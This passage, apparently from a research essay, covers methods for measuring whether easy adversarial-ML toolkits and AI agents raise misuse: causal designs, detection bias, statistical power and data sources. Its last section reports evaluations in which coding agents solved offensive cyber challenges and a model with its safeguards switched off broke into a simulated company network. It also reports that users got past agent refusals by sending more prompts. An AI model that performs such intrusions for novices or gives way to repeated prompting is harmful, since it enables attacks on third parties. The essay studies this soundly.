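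The calculation depends on the assumption that both attacks would have grown equally without the tool. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the two grew at the same pace before the tool appeared. Mosk did this kind of check, and also tested for an effect a year before his firms received the model. He found none, as expected if the assumption held. His main comparison group was Chinese firms, which Anthropic's rules already barred from using its models.

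His data also show that people may switch what they work on, which could distort a study of misuse. After the launch, outside researchers who had worked only on the chosen firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other firms' software, where they faced less competition from the AI. Attackers could similarly switch to an attack that has become easier. Suppose that both attacks would have risen to 26 incidents without the tool, but the tool led attackers to switch from the other attack to the easy one in four incidents. The counts would be 30 and 22, as before, and the estimated effect would again be 8. But the total would be 52 with or without the tool, so the apparent effect would come entirely from attackers switching. The researcher should therefore also check whether the total rises, and choose a comparison attack that appeals to different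 people.

With more than two attacks, the researcher can use measured usability instead of a simple yes or no:

log(expected incidents) = attack + month + β × usability

The first term allows some attacks to be more common than others, and the second allows for events that affect all attacks in a given month. Usability could be measured as the share of novices who succeed within two hours. If β were 1 and a new interface raised that share from 20% to 60%, the expected number of incidents would rise by about 49% (e⁰·⁴ ≈ 1.49). Toolkits add different attacks on different dates, which are recorded in their public release notes, so there should be many such changes in usability to study.

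### When better detection looks like more misuse

The estimate of 8 assumes that investigators notice the same share of both attacks throughout. A popular tool can change that share because it leaves traces that companies learn to search for, as they did with the name "artex".

Suppose investigators detect 20% of both attacks at first. After the tool appears, they detect 40% of the attack it performs and still only 20% of the other. Dividing each count by the detection rate gives the true number of incidents:

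| | Detected before | Detected after | True number before | True number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that gained an easy tool | 10 | 30 | 50 | 75 |
| Comparable attack without one | 10 | 22 | 50 | 110 |

True incidents rose by 25 for the attack with the tool and by 60 for the other, so the effect is now −35. A researcher who used only the detected incidents would have reported that the tool increased misuse, when it was associated with a smaller rise. Ratios show the same reversal, with a proportional effect of +36% for detected incidents and −32% for true ones.

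A much smaller change in detection would be enough to mislead researchers. If investigators detected about 27% of incidents involving the first attack instead of 20%, the 30 recorded incidents would represent 110 real ones, and the true effect would be zero.

One remedy is to measure detection directly by sending harmless test attacks, some made with the tool and some without it, to companies that agree to take part. Researchers would send them at random times and count how many the companies' staff notice. Repeating this every few months would replace the assumed detection rates in the table with measured ones. The test attacks would have to resemble real ones, which is difficult because nobody knows what undetected attacks look like.

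A related error arises if the study follows attackers or companies and researchers cannot tell which attackers had the tool. In simulations, *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models* (2022) found that sorting cases into the wrong group could make a harmful effect look beneficial or the reverse. It also found that two data sources with different error rates can together limit the range of possible effects. *Difference-in-Differences with a Misclassified Treatment* (2022) offers another correction, which requires a variable that affects only the chance of a wrong label. A change in how long companies keep their logs might qualify, as long as attackers don't know about it.

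### Too few incidents to count

Confirmed attacks on models are rare, and small numbers vary a lot by chance. If incidents happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the probability of seeing exactly k of them follows the Poisson formula:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

Suppose an attack normally causes two incidents a year. A researcher who accepts at most a 5% risk of a false alarm can't treat five incidents as evidence of a rise, because five or more would occur by chance in 5.3% of years. The researcher has to wait for six. Now suppose an easy tool doubles the true rate to four. Six or more incidents will occur in only about 21% of years, so the study will miss a doubling of misuse nearly four times out of five. Longer studies do better:

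| Years of data | Incidents expected at the old rate | Incidents needed to report a rise | Chance of detecting a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 21% |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 41% |
| 3 | 6 | 11 | 65% |
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 84% |

These figures are optimistic because they treat the old rate as known. A comparison attack adds uncertainty. In the difference-in-differences example, chance variation in the four counts gives the estimate of 8 a standard error of about 8.5 (√(10 + 30 + 10 + 22)). The true effect could plausibly be from −9 to 25, even with perfect detection.

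Real incidents also come in bursts, since one criminal group may attack many targets in a week. This makes the uncertainty greater than the Poisson formula implies. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that one standard forecasting method was unstable on sparse, irregular sightings of attacks on software flaws. Dates are unreliable too, as researchers noted in an earlier study that they cite, because organisations rarely publish when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter.

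Waiting five years is impractical when tools change every few months. Researchers could instead combine many attacks that became easier at different times, or count attempts, which are far more common than successes. They could also start from the incidents, as Allodi and Massacci did with software flaws. Researchers would match each attack method that criminals have used with several similar methods that criminals have not used, then check whether the used methods were more likely to have had an easy tool beforehand. This makes better use of a few dozen cases than waiting for new ones, but it can't correct for differences that the matching leaves out.

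### Where the data could come from

No single source covers attacks on models well, and the more informative ones tend to intrude more on people's privacy.

| Source | Main bias | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tool fingerprints in server logs | Misses people who change the default settings; includes authorised tests | High, because companies must search what customers send |
| Decoy models | Attract automatic scans and curious people; miss attacks on chosen targets | Moderate, because they record visitors' addresses and prompts |
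| AI companies' account records | Cover one company's customers and only the misuse it notices | High, because staff must read conversations |
| Incident reports | Favour attacks that victims notice and choose to disclose | Moderate, because details can identify victims |
| Surveys | Criminals seldom answer, or don't answer honestly | Low if anonymous |
| Forum posts | Include boasts and scams; miss private groups | Moderate, because people did not agree to take part |

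A fingerprint is a trace that a tool leaves in its output, such as a standard prompt or a label in a web request. Altered images may have them too. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (Nicholson, 2023) trained neural networks to recognise which attack method and settings had produced an altered image. The networks were right 85% of the time without seeing the original image. *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (Goebel, Bunk and colleagues, 2021) also identified attack settings from statistical patterns in the pixels. But a company would first have to find the altered images among its ordinary traffic. Several toolkits contain the same methods, so recognising the fast gradient sign method would not show whether the attacker used ART, Foolbox or their own code.

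A decoy model would be a chatbot or classifier that serves no real customers, so almost anyone who attacks it is either a criminal or exploring. The studies of DDoS-for-hire services show that decoys can record many attacks. One of the honeypot networks that Vu and colleagues used supplied 4.6 million attack records over two years, and another supplied 9.8 million. Those decoys record an attacker's request without passing harmful traffic on to a victim, and a decoy model could likewise give only harmless replies.

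Vu and colleagues also describe the limits of such data. The decoys recorded only certain kinds of attack, and some attackers may have avoided them. The alerts from NETSCOUT's customers covered only events of at least medium severity, so they could miss the short, weak attacks typical of cheap services. The researchers excluded the 31% of visits to the seized websites that they identified as automated, but they still could not count people exactly, since one person may use several internet addresses and many people may share one. They trusted their main conclusion more because all the attack datasets, despite these differences, suggested that the fall was brief. A study of toolkits should also check whether different datasets support the same conclusion.

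Decoys also raise ethical questions. Vu and colleagues mention the possibility of entrapment when police run fake criminal services. A decoy that attackers find on their own is easier to justify than one that researchers advertise on a hacking forum, and it would also give a less distorted picture of ordinary attackers.

AI companies have the most detailed records. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity, choosing those with enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques, so careful users and people who gave up after a few prompts are probably underrepresented. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis, because publishing the conversations would expose the users and perhaps their victims. A company could reduce the privacy risk by running the researchers' search itself and releasing only weekly totals.

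### Which results would support each side

Critics of easy tools would have a strong case if novices did much better with an easy toolkit than with a harder version of the same attack, and if confirmed incidents then rose faster for attacks that became easier than for other attacks. The total number of incidents would also have to rise, even after correction for changes in detection. The case would be stronger still if the additional attackers had no earlier record of attacks, because that would suggest that new people were carrying out attacks, not only that existing attackers had become more active.

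Supporters of easy-to-use tools would have a strong case if novices did about as well with the internet alone as with the toolkit, or if they did much better with the toolkit but incidents did not increase. The second result would suggest that motive or access limits misuse more than skill does, but it would be weak evidence unless the study was large enough to detect a rise that mattered. For example, if there were normally two incidents a year, one year of data would usually show "no significant increase" even if the underlying rate had doubled, so that finding would support neither side.

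Researchers would also have to weigh any rise in misuse against any rise in fixes, and say in advance how large an increase they would consider important. Otherwise each side of the debate could call the same result large or small.

### When AI agents write the attack

AI agents could make a toolkit's usability less relevant to misuse, because someone who can ask an agent to write an attack may not need software that packages it. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (June 2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the challenges from the RAND trial to Claude Code, a coding agent, with simple instructions that required hardly any knowledge of security. It solved every challenge they tried in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, including attacks that almost no participant had completed in eight hours with the chatbots of 2025. Sperisen and colleagues observe that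 unskilled attackers used to depend on malicious code from more skilled programmers, whereas an agent can now write and run such code on demand.

Newer models can do more. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute's hardest test so far simulates the network of a company producing sensitive commercial research. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts without human help, and that the fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so a member of the public could not expect the same result against a real company.

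In the model of the attacker's choice, an agent reduces the time and effort that the alternative takes. If the agent can produce a working attack with less of both than the toolkit requires, making the toolkit easier to use adds few attackers or none. This seems likely for many attacks on image classifiers, whose methods are public and whose code is short. But none of these tests involved attacking a machine learning model, and an agent, like a toolkit, would not supply access to the target. Commercial agents also refuse some requests. In the RAND trial, half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three further prompts.

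The opposite is also possible, because agents can run existing tools, as Artex's agents do. In a separate analysis of accounts it banned, Anthropic predicts that the most dangerous attackers will increasingly stand out by the software they use around a model, which lets the model link the stages of an attack without human help. A toolkit with clear commands and reliable output could then matter more, even if no person learned to use it. Researchers would have to measure usability for agents as well as for people.

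A trial can test both possibilities by randomly assigning novices to four groups: no help, a toolkit, an agent, or both. In an invented example, 5% succeed without help, 35% with the toolkit and 60% with the agent. If 65% succeed with both, the toolkit adds 30 percentage points for people without an agent but only 5 for people who have one. If 90% succeed with both, the toolkit adds 30 points for both groups. The researchers would also need to repeat the trial whenever much better models came out, since the RAND results from 2025 chatbots were out of date within months.
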